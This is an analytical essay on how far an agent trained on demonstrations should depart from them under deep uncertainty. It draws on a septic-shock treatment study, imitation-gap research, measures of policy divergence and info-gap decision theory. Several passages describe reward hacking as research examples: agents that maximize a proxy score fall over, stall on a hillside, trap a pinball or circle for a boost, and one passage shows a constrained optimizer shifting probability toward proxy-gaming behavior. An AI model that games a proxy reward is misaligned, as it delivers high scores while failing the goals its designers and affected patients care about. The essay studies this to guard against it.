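# How far an agent should depart from demonstrated behavior under deep uncertainty

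## Why an agent would leave demonstrated behavior, and why the limit is hard to set

Learning from demonstrations builds an automated decision maker from records of how people or other systems have acted. Engineers use it when they cannot write down everything that good performance involves, because the records of a skilled nurse or driver contain many precautions that nobody would think to list. An agent trained this way can copy the recorded behavior, or it can use the records to search for something better. Searching requires it to take actions that its demonstrators rarely or never took, and the records contain the least information about those actions. How far the agent should depart from the demonstrations is a question for both machine learning and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are unknown.

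In intensive care, for example, patients in septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure brought on by infection, usually receive norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. If the dose climbs too high, doctors may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. For the OVISS study (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), published in 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues trained an agent on hospital records to find the best time to start vasopressin. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions earn the most points under a scoring rule. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as subtracting 20 points for a death and adding 1 point for a decrease in the norepinephrine dose. The agent learned to start vasopressin early, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The review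 *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the clinicians' figure as 0.37. OVISS covered more than 14,000 patients and projected 19% lower odds of death under the agent's rule for starting vasopressin (95% confidence interval, 9% to 27%).

The agent did not treat any patients. The projection comes from off-policy evaluation, which applies a new rule to old records and estimates what would have happened. The records left out factors that affect survival, such as whether doctors had brought the infection under control, and Murray and colleagues note that a fairly weak hidden factor of this kind could account for the whole association. They also note that the pooled randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs show a much smaller and uncertain effect on deaths (a relative risk of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04). Zhang, Han and colleagues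 (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, found no average benefit from adding vasopressin in the first three hours of shock. They did not test the OVISS rule, and their interval in the larger of two databases runs from about 8 percentage points fewer deaths to 5 more, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Doctors also tend to give vasopressin to sicker patients, which makes any comparison of this sort less reliable.

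The doctors' recorded decisions are the demonstrations, and their distribution over actions, D, gives how often they took each action in each kind of situation. The trusted policy is the way of acting that produced the demonstrations. People rely on it to avoid certain bad outcomes, even if it is far from the best possible policy. An imitator is a learned model that predicts what the trusted policy would do. Designers often have only the imitator, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls "a mere approximation of a trusted policy". The difference between the imitator and the trusted policy matters most where there are few records. An agent that avoids only what it knows a doctor would never do may take an action there without any information about whether a doctor would, while an agent that avoids whatever a doctor *might* never do has to hold back or ask.

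The scoring rule is a proxy reward, a stated score that only partly matches what the designers want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true performance of an action a as U(a) + I(a), where U is the proxy reward and I is an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. A side effect missing from the OVISS score would belong to I. Good doctors attend to such things without being told, so an agent that stays close to D gets some protection from their habits, while an agent that follows U alone gets none.

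### Copying too much and optimizing too hard

One of Carey's experiments produced both errors with the same proxy reward. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot stay up and hop forward, and the proxy reward was the robot's average forward lean. Carey and a volunteer recorded about 3,800 attempts, and an imitator learned from all of them. A second agent, called a quantilizer, learned only from the top 1% of attempts, ranked by lean, and did substantially better than the imitator on the true task. A third agent maximized lean, so it leaned forward and fell over.

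Among the human attempts, those with more lean were also better, so the score was a useful guide as long as the agent chose among things people had done. Outside that range, a higher score no longer meant a better attempt. The imitator made no use of the score, while the maximizer relied on it even where it no longer tracked quality. The evidence that ignoring the score loses something useful is weaker than the evidence that maximizing it goes wrong. In Carey's two other tasks, selective copying did somewhat worse than plain copying, whereas full optimization gamed the score in all three. In the other two, a car stayed on a hillside instead of driving to the finish, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Carey also cites an older case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent circled endlessly to hit a single boost and never completed the race.

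The case for leaving human data behind rests on larger gains than a robot that hops a little better. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes that case strongly. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, and an imitator of human masters would have missed them. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker, and became the first program to reach a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that can be drawn from human data is approaching a limit. They also argue that an imitator inherits its teachers' mistakes. For example, an agent trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events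 by spirits.

In chess and formal proof, unlike in treating septic shock, any win or valid proof counts as success, so U is very nearly the whole of what the designer wants and there is little for I to cover. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier game-playing agents did not extend to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They propose taking rewards from measured consequences, such as heart rate or exam results, and letting users' feedback correct how the agent combines them. Trial and error could then fix a badly chosen reward, though they concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed and that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in.

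This answer seems reasonable for errors that are noticed early and can be undone, but it is weaker in intensive care. The norepinephrine dose is the kind of measured quantity they have in mind, and it can still mislead. If all points count equally, a patient who has 21 dose decreases and then dies scores 1, which is higher than the 0 for a patient who survives with no decreases. Murray and colleagues raise the general concern that small rewards may add up to outweigh the penalty for death, and suggest rerunning the analysis with weights that make this impossible. Nobody has shown that the OVISS agent went wrong in this way.

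Even if the score measured exactly what it should, the agent would still have to estimate how well each action does on it, and those estimates contain errors. Suppose a hundred rarely tried treatments are all exactly as good as the usual one, whose results are well established, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. On average, the best-looking of the hundred will appear better than the usual treatment by about two and a half standard errors. An agent that compares many actions and picks the one with the highest estimate is therefore selecting partly for error, and the errors can be larger when it has fewer records.

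### How deep the uncertainty goes

If designers knew how large those errors were and how often each size occurred, they could correct for them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this risk, and used uncertainty for cases in which the probabilities are unknown. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) replaced the two categories with a scale. Statistical uncertainty, the level closest to complete determinism, is adequately described by probabilities. At the next level, scenario uncertainty, analysts can list what might happen but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to attach probabilities. In recognised ignorance they lack even a sound basis for the list, and in total ignorance they do not know what they are missing. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) matches statistical uncertainty to risk and scenario uncertainty to uncertainty in Knight's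 sense. It suggests adding a level between them for evidence that supports a range of probabilities but no single figure within it.

Uncertainty is deep when the evidence does not support a single probability distribution over outcomes, or a settled model of them. This includes Knight's uncertainty, in which the probabilities are missing, and also covers cases where the model itself is in doubt.

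The OVISS result involves several levels of uncertainty. The confidence interval around the projected benefit expresses statistical uncertainty. It is valid only if 14 measurements of a patient's current state are enough to predict what happens next, and if the recorded patients resemble future ones. Walker and colleagues warn that an analysis confined to statistical uncertainty assumes the model is reasonably good and the data representative. Where those assumptions fail, the interval can be narrow and still far from the truth. If an agent proposed a combination of drugs that no doctor had ever given, the uncertainty would be closer to recognised ignorance.

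Not everyone accepts that probabilities are ever unavailable. A reader of an essay by the engineer Ben-Haim, in *Managing innovation dilemmas*, objected that there are good methods for getting subjective probabilities from experts and asked why he left them out. Ben-Haim replied that anyone who knows the probabilities should use them, but that no one knows the probabilities of inventions and discoveries that have not yet appeared. An expert can always name a number, but the dispute is over whether it carries information. For a well-recorded action it does, because the data will soon outweigh a poor first guess. When an action appears only twice in the records, the estimate depends mainly on the guess, and a limit computed from it mostly reflects whoever made the guess.

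### Good enough, the worst case, and the dilemma of the new

One way to choose without a full set of probabilities is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for setting a standard and accepting an option that meets it, even if it may not be the best. Under deep uncertainty, an option may be good enough on one view of the facts and not on another, so Mogensen and Thorstad call an option robustly satisfactory if it is good enough across a suitably wide range of possibilities. Suppose usual care leads to 40 deaths per 100 patients, with credible readings of the evidence ranging from 38 to 43. A new rule has an estimate of 35, with readings from 28 to 50. If the standard is at most 45 deaths, usual care meets it on every reading, but the new rule does not. If the standard is at most 37, usual care fails on every reading, while the new rule meets it on some.

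Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, requires no standard. It selects the option whose worst case is best. With the same invented figures, that is usual care, whose worst case is 43 deaths, compared with 50 under the new rule. Carey's analysis takes this form, seeking the strategy with the best guaranteed performance across all the implicit rewards that the demonstrations leave open. Maximin's weakness is that the choice depends on where each range ends. An analyst who thought the reading of 50 far-fetched and ended the new rule's range at 42 would choose the new rule instead. Ben-Haim holds that there is no known worst case under severe uncertainty, which would mean that someone has to decide where any range ends.

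The two invented options are an example of what Ben-Haim calls an innovation dilemma. The new option has a better estimate than the old one, but because it is new, people know less about how wrong its estimate may be. An agent considering whether to leave its demonstrations nearly always faces this dilemma, because the new option lacks the old one's long record. Ben-Haim advises the decision-maker to decide which outcomes are essential and choose the option that secures them over the widest range of error. This is called robust satisficing, and his info-gap theory provides a way to calculate it.

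The same critic found the approach remarkably risk averse, because it seemed to rule out every plan under which a ruinous loss was possible. Ben-Haim answered that the decision maker controls the trade-off, and can ask for a modest outcome with a lot of protection against surprise or a better outcome with less. That answers the charge of built-in risk aversion, but it also means that the limit on departing from demonstrated behavior depends heavily on the outcome somebody chose.

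More knowledge would ease the dilemma, but someone usually has to try the new option to gain that knowledge. Sometimes existing practice already varies enough to learn from. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 with starting at 0.4. Both thresholds lie within current usual practice in the United States, and doctors can still depart from them for a particular patient. The OVISS agent's median of 0.20 falls between the two, so the agent was unusual mostly in how often it would do something that some doctors already do.

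### What would make a stopping point principled

A stopping point is a method's limit on how far the agent should depart from demonstrated behavior. Any number could serve as that limit, but three tests seem reasonable for deciding whether it is principled.

The limit should follow from stated inputs. Two people who agree about the records, the possible errors and the harm they are willing to accept should reach the same limit. If they reach different limits, they should be able to find the input they disagree about. An instruction to depart "when the gain looks large enough" fails because it doesn't specify how large a gain is enough.

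The limit should also not depend on choices that have no bearing on the problem, such as units. Suppose a designer measures departure by adding the difference in dose to the difference in hours. Switching from micrograms to nanograms multiplies the first term by a thousand and puts an agent that was within the limit far outside it, though no patient's treatment has changed. The way a designer divides up the options can also affect the limit. If the agent may use the best tenth of the entries on a list of actions, splitting "start early" into five dose bands changes which actions are in the best tenth. The length of the time steps can matter too. When a designer cuts a record into intervals half as long, a slow reduction in dose may earn twice as many points under a rule like the one in OVISS, while a death still subtracts 20 points.

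The inputs should be justifiable by evidence or by the values of those affected, and this is the hardest test to meet. The international guideline on sepsis weakly suggests adding vasopressin at norepinephrine doses between 0.25 and 0.5, a threshold that Zhang and colleagues trace to expert practice, not randomized trials. The threshold may be a good one, but an agent held to it would be relying on the custom it was supposed to improve. Murray and colleagues observe that the scoring rule, which assigns 20 points to a death, also has no empirical calibration. Evidence could show how well a falling dose predicts survival, but not how to weigh a death against a survivor's lasting disability, which is for patients and the people who answer to them to decide.

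Walker and colleagues, writing about activities that might cause harm, ask who should bear the burden of proof and who should run the risk of a wrong decision. In the hospital, patients run that risk either way. They may die because of a bad new rule, and more than 40% already die in the hospital under the present one. Putting the whole burden of proof on the new rule is therefore a choice about which risk patients run, whether or not the limit's designers meant to make it. Careful derivation doesn't help if the starting numbers are arbitrary. If the OVISS designers had set the penalty for a death at 200 points, an equally rigorous derivation might have led to a different rule for the same patients.

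## Establishing what the demonstrations cover and how departure is measured

Any limit on departure depends first on how much evidence the records contain about each choice, which can vary greatly within one data set. An action has good coverage in a situation if the demonstrators took it there often enough for an analyst to estimate its results. The support of D is the set of actions to which D gives nonzero probability.

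### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar situations

Suppose the records include 300 patients much like the current one, and no doctor gave any of them vasopressin in the first hour. Early vasopressin is then an unfamiliar action in a familiar situation. The agent has good evidence about how such patients do under usual care, and the doctors' choices are at least weak evidence that they had a reason to avoid early vasopressin. Now suppose the patient has a combination of illnesses that appears nowhere in the records. The agent has no outcomes for any action, including usual care, and it cannot fall back on copying because it has no record of what doctors do for such patients.

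The simplest imitator counts actions, and it handles both cases badly. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a two-part formula. In a situation that appears in the records, the imitator takes each action as often as the demonstrators did. In any other situation, it gives every action the same probability. An untried drug therefore gets zero probability for the familiar patient, and the same probability as standard treatment for the strange one. The records don't justify the zero, because an action that doctors take 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 decisions. With only three decisions on record, an action that doctors take 63% of the time has the same chance of being missing.

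Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that these false zeros can do lasting damage. In some problems, when an imitator is trained on fewer than 50 demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy limited to the actions it might try comes within 0.001 of the demonstrator's average score. Running the imitator to collect more data doesn't help, because it never tries the missing action. They propose training the imitator on the whole range of behavior that the demonstrations leave plausible, which is wider where there are fewer demonstrations. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes a related point about language models. Methods such as generating many answers and keeping the best succeed only if the model already gives good answers enough probability, and the usual measure of prediction quality can be a poor guide to whether it does.

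An imitator that spreads probability over many actions is a better starting point for learning, but it may be a worse baseline for measuring departure. Where demonstrations are few, it gives some probability to actions that the trusted policy would never take, so an agent that takes them will appear to have departed very little.

There is no comparable remedy when a situation is missing from the demonstrations altogether. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs problems in which a hidden coin flip decides the right first action in each starting situation. If a situation is absent from the data, the data contain no information about its coin flip, so every learning method can only guess.

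Analysts also have to decide what counts as the same situation, since few patients will match exactly on the 14 measurements that the OVISS agent used. The share of situations that look familiar can range from almost none with fine groupings to nearly all with coarse ones. Some rules for limiting departure directly use counts of past actions, which depend on the grouping.

### How small errors compound

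An imitator that is nearly right at each step can still go badly wrong over a long sequence. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and one mistake takes it somewhere its demonstrators never went, from which it doesn't recover. On average, it spends about half a step off course in a 10-step sequence and about 37 steps off course in a 100-step sequence. The time off course grows about seventyfold when the sequence becomes ten times as long, because a longer sequence has more chances for a mistake and more steps left after one.

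Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a general version of this result. For an imitator that learns by counting, the expected shortfall from the demonstrator's score is at most proportional to H²S/T, apart from a logarithmic factor, where H is the number of steps, S the number of situations and T the number of demonstrations. Without information about rewards, no other method can do much better in the worst case. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound, so keeping the bound the same takes roughly four times as many demonstrations.

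Errors can grow faster still when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that an imitator can meet a standard bound on its training error and still have errors that grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. If the agent commits to k actions at a time, the bound falls to (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 5, this reduces it from about a million to 1,296, ignoring constants. Acting on slightly old observations gives the same reduction. The lower bounds in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) imply that longer demonstrations do not help in this way. The reason seems to be that a good fit to demonstrations guarantees a match only near the paths the demonstrators followed, a point made in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield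 Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

A common response is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. This method, called DAgger, adds demonstrations for the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. It helps less when the world changes after training. For example, a hospital might begin to admit sicker patients, which would be a problem even if its agent copied the demonstrations perfectly. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats these two problems separately and adds a controller that compensates for differences between the real system and the one in the demonstrations.

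Deliberate departures can compound, as mistakes can. An agent that takes one unusual action may spend the rest of the sequence in situations it has no records of, so a limit applied to each step separately can miss most of the risk.

### The imitation gap

Copying can also fail when records are plentiful and the imitator is accurate, if the demonstrators knew something the agent does not. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio et al., 2024) describes a car that learns from drivers in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The drivers could see far ahead, so they never demonstrated the slow, reactive driving that the car needs. Researchers call this the imitation gap. In a maze experiment, the demonstrators always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it, so they never demonstrated the searching that the learner, which could see only nearby cells, needed to do. Copying worked when both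 had the same view, whether full or partial.

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, reduce the problem to two doors. Behind one is gold, worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger, which costs 100. The agent can pay 1 point to listen for the tiger. The demonstrator already knows where the tiger is, so it opens the right door every time and never listens. Over many rounds, the learner sees the demonstrator open each door half the time. If it copies that, it meets the tiger half the time and averages −45 points. If listening is perfectly reliable, an agent that listens first gets 9. (Both figures ignore any discount for delay.)

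More demonstrations would not help. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that a learner trying to match a teacher with private information can do no better than match the teacher's average behavior across everything the teacher might have known. The remaining error equals the information the teacher's action gives about the private facts. With the two doors, that is the answer to one yes-or-no question, or about 0.69 nats.

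Private information can also mislead an agent that tries to estimate the effects of actions. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. An agent whose records omit the season may learn that higher prices increase sales. Shao's methods use a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the action, such as the price of fuel. Where such a variable exists, an analyst can separate the effect of price from the effect of the season. In the vasopressin records, the severity of the patient's illness plays a similar role to the season.

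Vuorio and colleagues address the two-door problem by having the agent infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve instead of copying the demonstrator's actions. The agent uses the demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over reward functions, taking into account that the demonstrator knew where the tiger was. It can learn this way that gold is good and tigers are bad, but not how large the penalty for listening is, because the demonstrator never listened. The designers therefore supply a prior, a distribution chosen in advance, over a number k. They list the situations in which exploring is allowed and set the reward in those situations to k times the largest possible reward. The agent then computes the policy with the best expected result, given these rewards and its uncertainty about the doors.

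With a maximum reward of 10, the true penalty for listening corresponds to k = −0.1. As k approached 1, the agent listened and found the gold more often, but at k = 1 it listened forever and never opened a door. At low values, it moved back toward plain copying. In a larger maze that the agent saw as an image, a suitable prior made it behave much like an agent with a hand-written reward, while without the prior it began by choosing a door at random. A range of middle values of k worked about equally well. The two-door numbers help explain why. With perfectly reliable hearing, listening once beats guessing as long as the penalty is less than 55 points, so the designers don't need to know the penalty precisely.

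That is encouraging for anyone who wants a limit that doesn't depend on an arbitrary number, though the tasks were very simple. The designers listed in advance which places were safe to explore and gave the agent the correct method for inferring the hidden facts. They suggest that in practice the list could come from other policies that are safe but not expert. Grislain and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say that closing the gap always requires prior information about the desired behavior. In a hospital, somebody would have to specify which diagnostic tests are safe to try and how much each would burden the patient.

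Much of the work since then has supplied the missing information in other ways. Grislain and colleagues added a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, which reduced failures in simulated cars that had learned from human drivers. In *BEAC* (2025), human demonstrators switch openly between exploring and doing the task while teaching a robot to remove a rock buried in sand, so that the records contain some exploration for the robot to copy.

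Other researchers change the teacher. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained agents to assign patients to doctors as requests came in. A planner given every future request had an average cost of 1,299, compared with 1,647 for one that planned over simulated futures. Yet agents trained on the second planner did better, because its decisions made sense without knowledge of the future. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found that copying a fully informed expert became less competitive as they added noise to a simulated robot's movements, and that training the expert with extra noise could make it a better teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalizes the teacher for behavior that the student can't reproduce. *RAIL* (2026) finds that this helps, but not enough when private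 information leads the teacher to a completely different strategy. It also finds that DAgger improves on plain copying but doesn't close the gap, because the expert's answers still rely on information the student lacks.

Hossain and colleagues looked for where the gap between teacher and student is small. Both were the same language model, but only the teacher could see the solution to each mathematics problem. When the smallest model had begun an attempt that would end in a wrong answer, the teacher could continue it to the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%. Training only on attempts with verified answers improved average scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes. The original method's gain fell from 3.05 points in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest.

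Few of these remedies would work for old hospital records, because nobody can go back and retrain the doctors who made them or hide from those doctors what they saw at the bedside. An agent learning from such records needs better measurements, a specified penalty for gathering information, or someone to ask.

### Three ways to measure departure

To limit departure, designers also need a reference policy to measure it from and a way to express the difference as a number. Suppose that in one situation doctors continue the present treatment 90% of the time, call a senior colleague 9.9% of the time and give an unusually large dose 0.1% of the time. We can use these frequencies, D, as the reference policy and compare two new policies with it.

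| | Continue | Call a colleague | Large dose | Largest ratio | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, D | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.099 | 0.38 |
| Policy B | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0.099 | 0.10 |

The largest ratio is the highest value, across all actions, of the new probability divided by the old. Policy A makes the large dose 100 times as common, so its largest ratio is 100. Total variation distance is the amount of probability moved between actions, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0.099 for both policies. KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of the actions' ratios, weighted by how often the new policy takes each action. For policy A, the large dose contributes 0.10 × ln(100), or about 0.46, and the two actions that became less common reduce the total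 to 0.38.

The choice of measure greatly affects how often the agent may take a dangerous action. Suppose a designer sets each limit just high enough to permit policy B, and the agent then gives the large dose as often as the limit allows. Under a limit on the largest ratio, the frequency of the large dose can rise from 0.1% to 0.11%. It can rise to about 3.9% under a limit on KL divergence, and to 10% under a limit on total variation, which is about ninety times the frequency that the ratio limit permits.

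*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves a further weakness of total variation. If an agent maximizes its proxy reward under a limit on total variation, any action that becomes more likely than under the reference policy must be optimal for the proxy reward. If the agent gave extra probability to a suboptimal action, it could move a little of that probability to an optimal one, which would raise the expected reward without increasing the total variation. All the probability the agent adds therefore goes to the actions with the highest proxy reward, however rare they were under the reference policy. This holds even when the reference policy copies the trusted policy perfectly, so if the highest-scoring behavior is a way of gaming the proxy reward, the agent will shift probability to that behavior.

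KL divergence and the largest ratio both become infinite if the agent takes an action whose reference probability is zero, so any finite limit rules such actions out. This protection fails if the reference is an imitator that gives some probability to actions the trusted policy never takes. Suppose the trusted policy never gives a certain drug, but the imitator puts the chance at half a percent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the trusted policy. Limiting the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore doesn't limit its divergence from the trusted policy, even when the imitator's probabilities are close to the trusted policy's.

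The direction of comparison also matters, because a limit on how much more common an action can become does not stop the agent from dropping a precaution. Policy B is closer to D on both the largest ratio and KL divergence, yet it has stopped calling senior colleagues altogether. Wagenmaker and colleagues use the opposite comparison, requiring the new policy to keep at least a fixed fraction of the demonstrator's probability for every action. Policy A meets this requirement for fractions up to about half, while policy B fails it for any fraction because it keeps none of the probability of calling senior colleagues.

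The ratios multiply over a sequence. An agent that stays within a ratio of 1.11 at every step can make a particular sequence of 50 actions about 185 times as common as it is in the demonstrations. KL divergence adds up across steps, so designers who set a KL limit have to decide whether it applies to each step or to the whole sequence.

All of these measures use only probabilities, so changing the unit from micrograms to nanograms does not affect them. They do depend on how a designer groups actions. If a hospital records calls to colleagues and large doses together as "other", policy A's largest ratio falls from 100 to 1.5 and its KL divergence from 0.38 to about 0.01. Policy A is then closer to D than policy B is on both KL divergence and total variation, although nobody's behavior has changed.

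None of the measures reflects harm. If the rare action in the table were a harmless change of saline supplier, every figure would be the same. In the tiger problem, an agent that opens a door at random matches the demonstrated frequencies exactly, so its departure is zero on all three measures, but it loses 45 points on average. An agent that always listens first has a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, but it gets the gold. A limit on departure keeps the agent safe only if the reference policy is safe to follow with only the knowledge the agent has, and designers have to establish that separately.

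## Computing robustness and opportuneness with info-gap theory

Unlike the measures of departure, info-gap theory begins with the worst outcome a decision-maker could accept. An analyst then calculates how wrong the estimates could be before an option gave a worse outcome. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, but it needs a best estimate for each option and a scale for measuring errors in that estimate.

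Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory at the Technion in Haifa. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* traces it from the assay of materials to mechanical systems and then to mechanical reliability. Engineers had usually studied reliability by estimating the probability that a structure would do its job. Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* explains that many of the uncertainties came from new materials, unfamiliar environments or new uses of existing technology, and that verifying a probability distribution for them could be arduous. In a 1996 book, Ben-Haim asked how wrong the models and data could be while a design still met its requirements. His 2001 and 2006 books extended this question to decisions in general. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes another aim of the general theory, which is to find out whether a decision can "exploit favorable surprises".

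### From a best estimate to a robustness figure

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, starts with a beam that rests on a support at each end. Suppose an engineer's best estimate is that every metre of the beam will carry 6 kilonewtons. The true load may differ from this and vary along the beam, but nobody knows by how much.

Ben-Haim writes the best estimate as ũ and the unknown truth as u. The analyst builds a family of sets, U(h), around the estimate, where h is the horizon of uncertainty. For the beam, U(h) contains every pattern of load that stays within h of the estimate at every point. At h = 0, the set contains only the estimate. As h grows, the set takes in more patterns without losing any, and h has no upper limit. The analyst doesn't know how large the set must be to contain the true load, or which load in a given set is the true one.

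The analyst also needs a model of outcomes, which gives the result of each option for each possible truth, and a requirement that the result must meet. Suppose the beam is 4 metres long and fails if the bending moment exceeds 20 kilonewton-metres. The model is then the standard formula for the bending moment, and the requirement is that the moment stay at or below 20. The most damaging load in U(h) is h above the estimate everywhere, and it produces a bending moment of (6 + h) × 4²/8, or 12 + 2h. This reaches 20 when h = 4. The beam's robustness is therefore 4 kilonewtons per metre, so it will hold under every pattern of load within 4 of the estimate, including uneven patterns that the analyst has not tested.

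### The two functions

For an option q with loss L(q, u), a largest acceptable loss Lc and a hoped-for windfall loss Lw, the definitions are:

Robustness: ĥ(q, Lc) = the largest h such that L(q, u) ≤ Lc for every u in U(h)

Opportuneness: β̂(q, Lw) = the smallest h such that L(q, u) ≤ Lw for some u in U(h)

Robustness is the largest error in the estimate for which the loss is guaranteed to stay at or below Lc, while opportuneness is the smallest error that could produce the windfall. An option with an opportuneness of 2 could produce the windfall if the estimate were wrong by 2 units in a favorable direction, but such an error need not be likely. Higher robustness is better, but lower opportuneness is better because a smaller favorable error would be enough. Robustness is zero if the estimated loss is already above Lc, and opportuneness is infinite if no error could produce the windfall.

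Robustness falls as the requirement tightens. Each set U(h) contains all the smaller ones, so the largest loss in the set cannot fall as h grows, and it reaches a lower Lc at a smaller h. When Lc equals the estimated loss, any additional loss violates the requirement, so robustness is zero if an arbitrarily small error could increase the loss.

Every option has zero robustness at its own estimated outcome, even one that people have measured for decades. Ben-Haim argues from this zero that people should not rank options by estimated outcomes, but the zero alone doesn't establish that. Options differ in how quickly their robustness rises as the requirement loosens. Loosening it slightly adds a lot of robustness to a well-known option and much less to a poorly known one.

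### The light brown apple moth

The light brown apple moth is native to Australia and reportedly feeds on more than 250 types of plants. In 2007 it turned up in Berkeley, California. Federal and state officials began an eradication program that included spraying moth pheromones from aircraft, and the federal government allocated about $90 million to it over two years. Several entomologists at the University of California objected that the moth had probably been there for decades, was doing no damage to crops and could not be eradicated. A state court suspended the aerial spraying in 2008, and officials later concluded that the moth had spread too far to eradicate.

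Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt (2013), in *Policy Dilemma of Innovation*, turned the dispute into a worked example, using figures typical of the case at various stages. Their pessimists expect the moth to cause losses of $1.1 billion a year whatever the government does. Their activists expect a program costing $0.09 billion to hold the annual loss to $0.55 billion, but concede that it could do collateral damage, for example to human health, and end up worse than the pessimists' figure. Their optimists expect no loss. The main analysis leaves the optimists out as a precaution and gives the policy maker two options, in billions of dollars:

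| | Program cost, f | Estimated loss, ũ | Estimated total loss, f + ũ | Error scale, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Intervene | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The error scale is a rough measure of how far each estimate might be off, which may come from historical variation or from expert judgment. It is larger for intervention because the effects of the program are less familiar. U(h) contains every loss u within h error scales of the estimate, so the largest total loss in U(h) is f + ũ + hs. Setting this equal to Lc and solving for h gives

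robustness = (Lc − estimated total loss) / error scale

or zero if that is negative. For doing nothing, robustness is (Lc − 1.1)/0.2, and for intervening it is (Lc − 0.64)/0.55.

| Largest acceptable loss, Lc | Robustness of doing nothing | Robustness of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1.36 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.50 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.00 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

If the policy maker can't accept a loss above about $1.36 billion, intervening is the more robust choice. If larger losses are acceptable, doing nothing is more robust, even though its estimated loss is much higher. When robustness is plotted against the largest acceptable loss, Lc, the line for doing nothing starts further to the right but rises more steeply, and the two lines cross at about $1.36 billion.

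The height of the crossing point is the difference between the estimated total losses divided by the difference between the error scales, (1.10 − 0.64)/(0.55 − 0.20), or about 1.31. This is the estimated improvement from intervening per extra unit of error scale. For someone who wants protection against errors of up to 1.31 scales, intervening guarantees a lower loss. For more protection than that, doing nothing does. With protection against errors of up to three scales, for example, doing nothing keeps the loss to at most $1.70 billion, while intervening keeps it to at most $2.29 billion.

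With this formula, the lines cross above zero only when the option with the better estimate also has the larger error scale, which is Ben-Haim's innovation dilemma. An option with both the better estimate and the smaller error scale is more robust at every requirement it can meet. Ben-Haim and colleagues show how a policy maker's beliefs can produce this result, by weighting the three groups of experts according to how credible the policy maker finds them. With 70% of the weight on the optimists and 15% on each of the other groups, the estimated one-year loss is about $0.33 billion for doing nothing and $0.34 billion for intervening. Doing nothing also has the smaller error scale, so there is no dilemma. The dilemma returns with 20% on the optimists and 40% on each of the other groups. Info-gap theory can therefore use probabilities where people have them and measure robustness to errors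 in what remains.

A two-year version bears more directly on how gradually an agent should depart from familiar behavior. The government can intervene in both years, either one or neither, and losses in the second year count for 70% as much as losses in the first. The lines for these four policies all cross at the same point, near a total loss of $2.3 billion. Intervening in both years is the most robust policy below that point, and never intervening is the most robust above it. Intervening in only one year is never the most robust choice, although many officials would probably want to try the program for a year before committing to it. This is because Ben-Haim and colleagues leave out the main advantage of a cautious trial, which is that officials could use what they learn in the first year.

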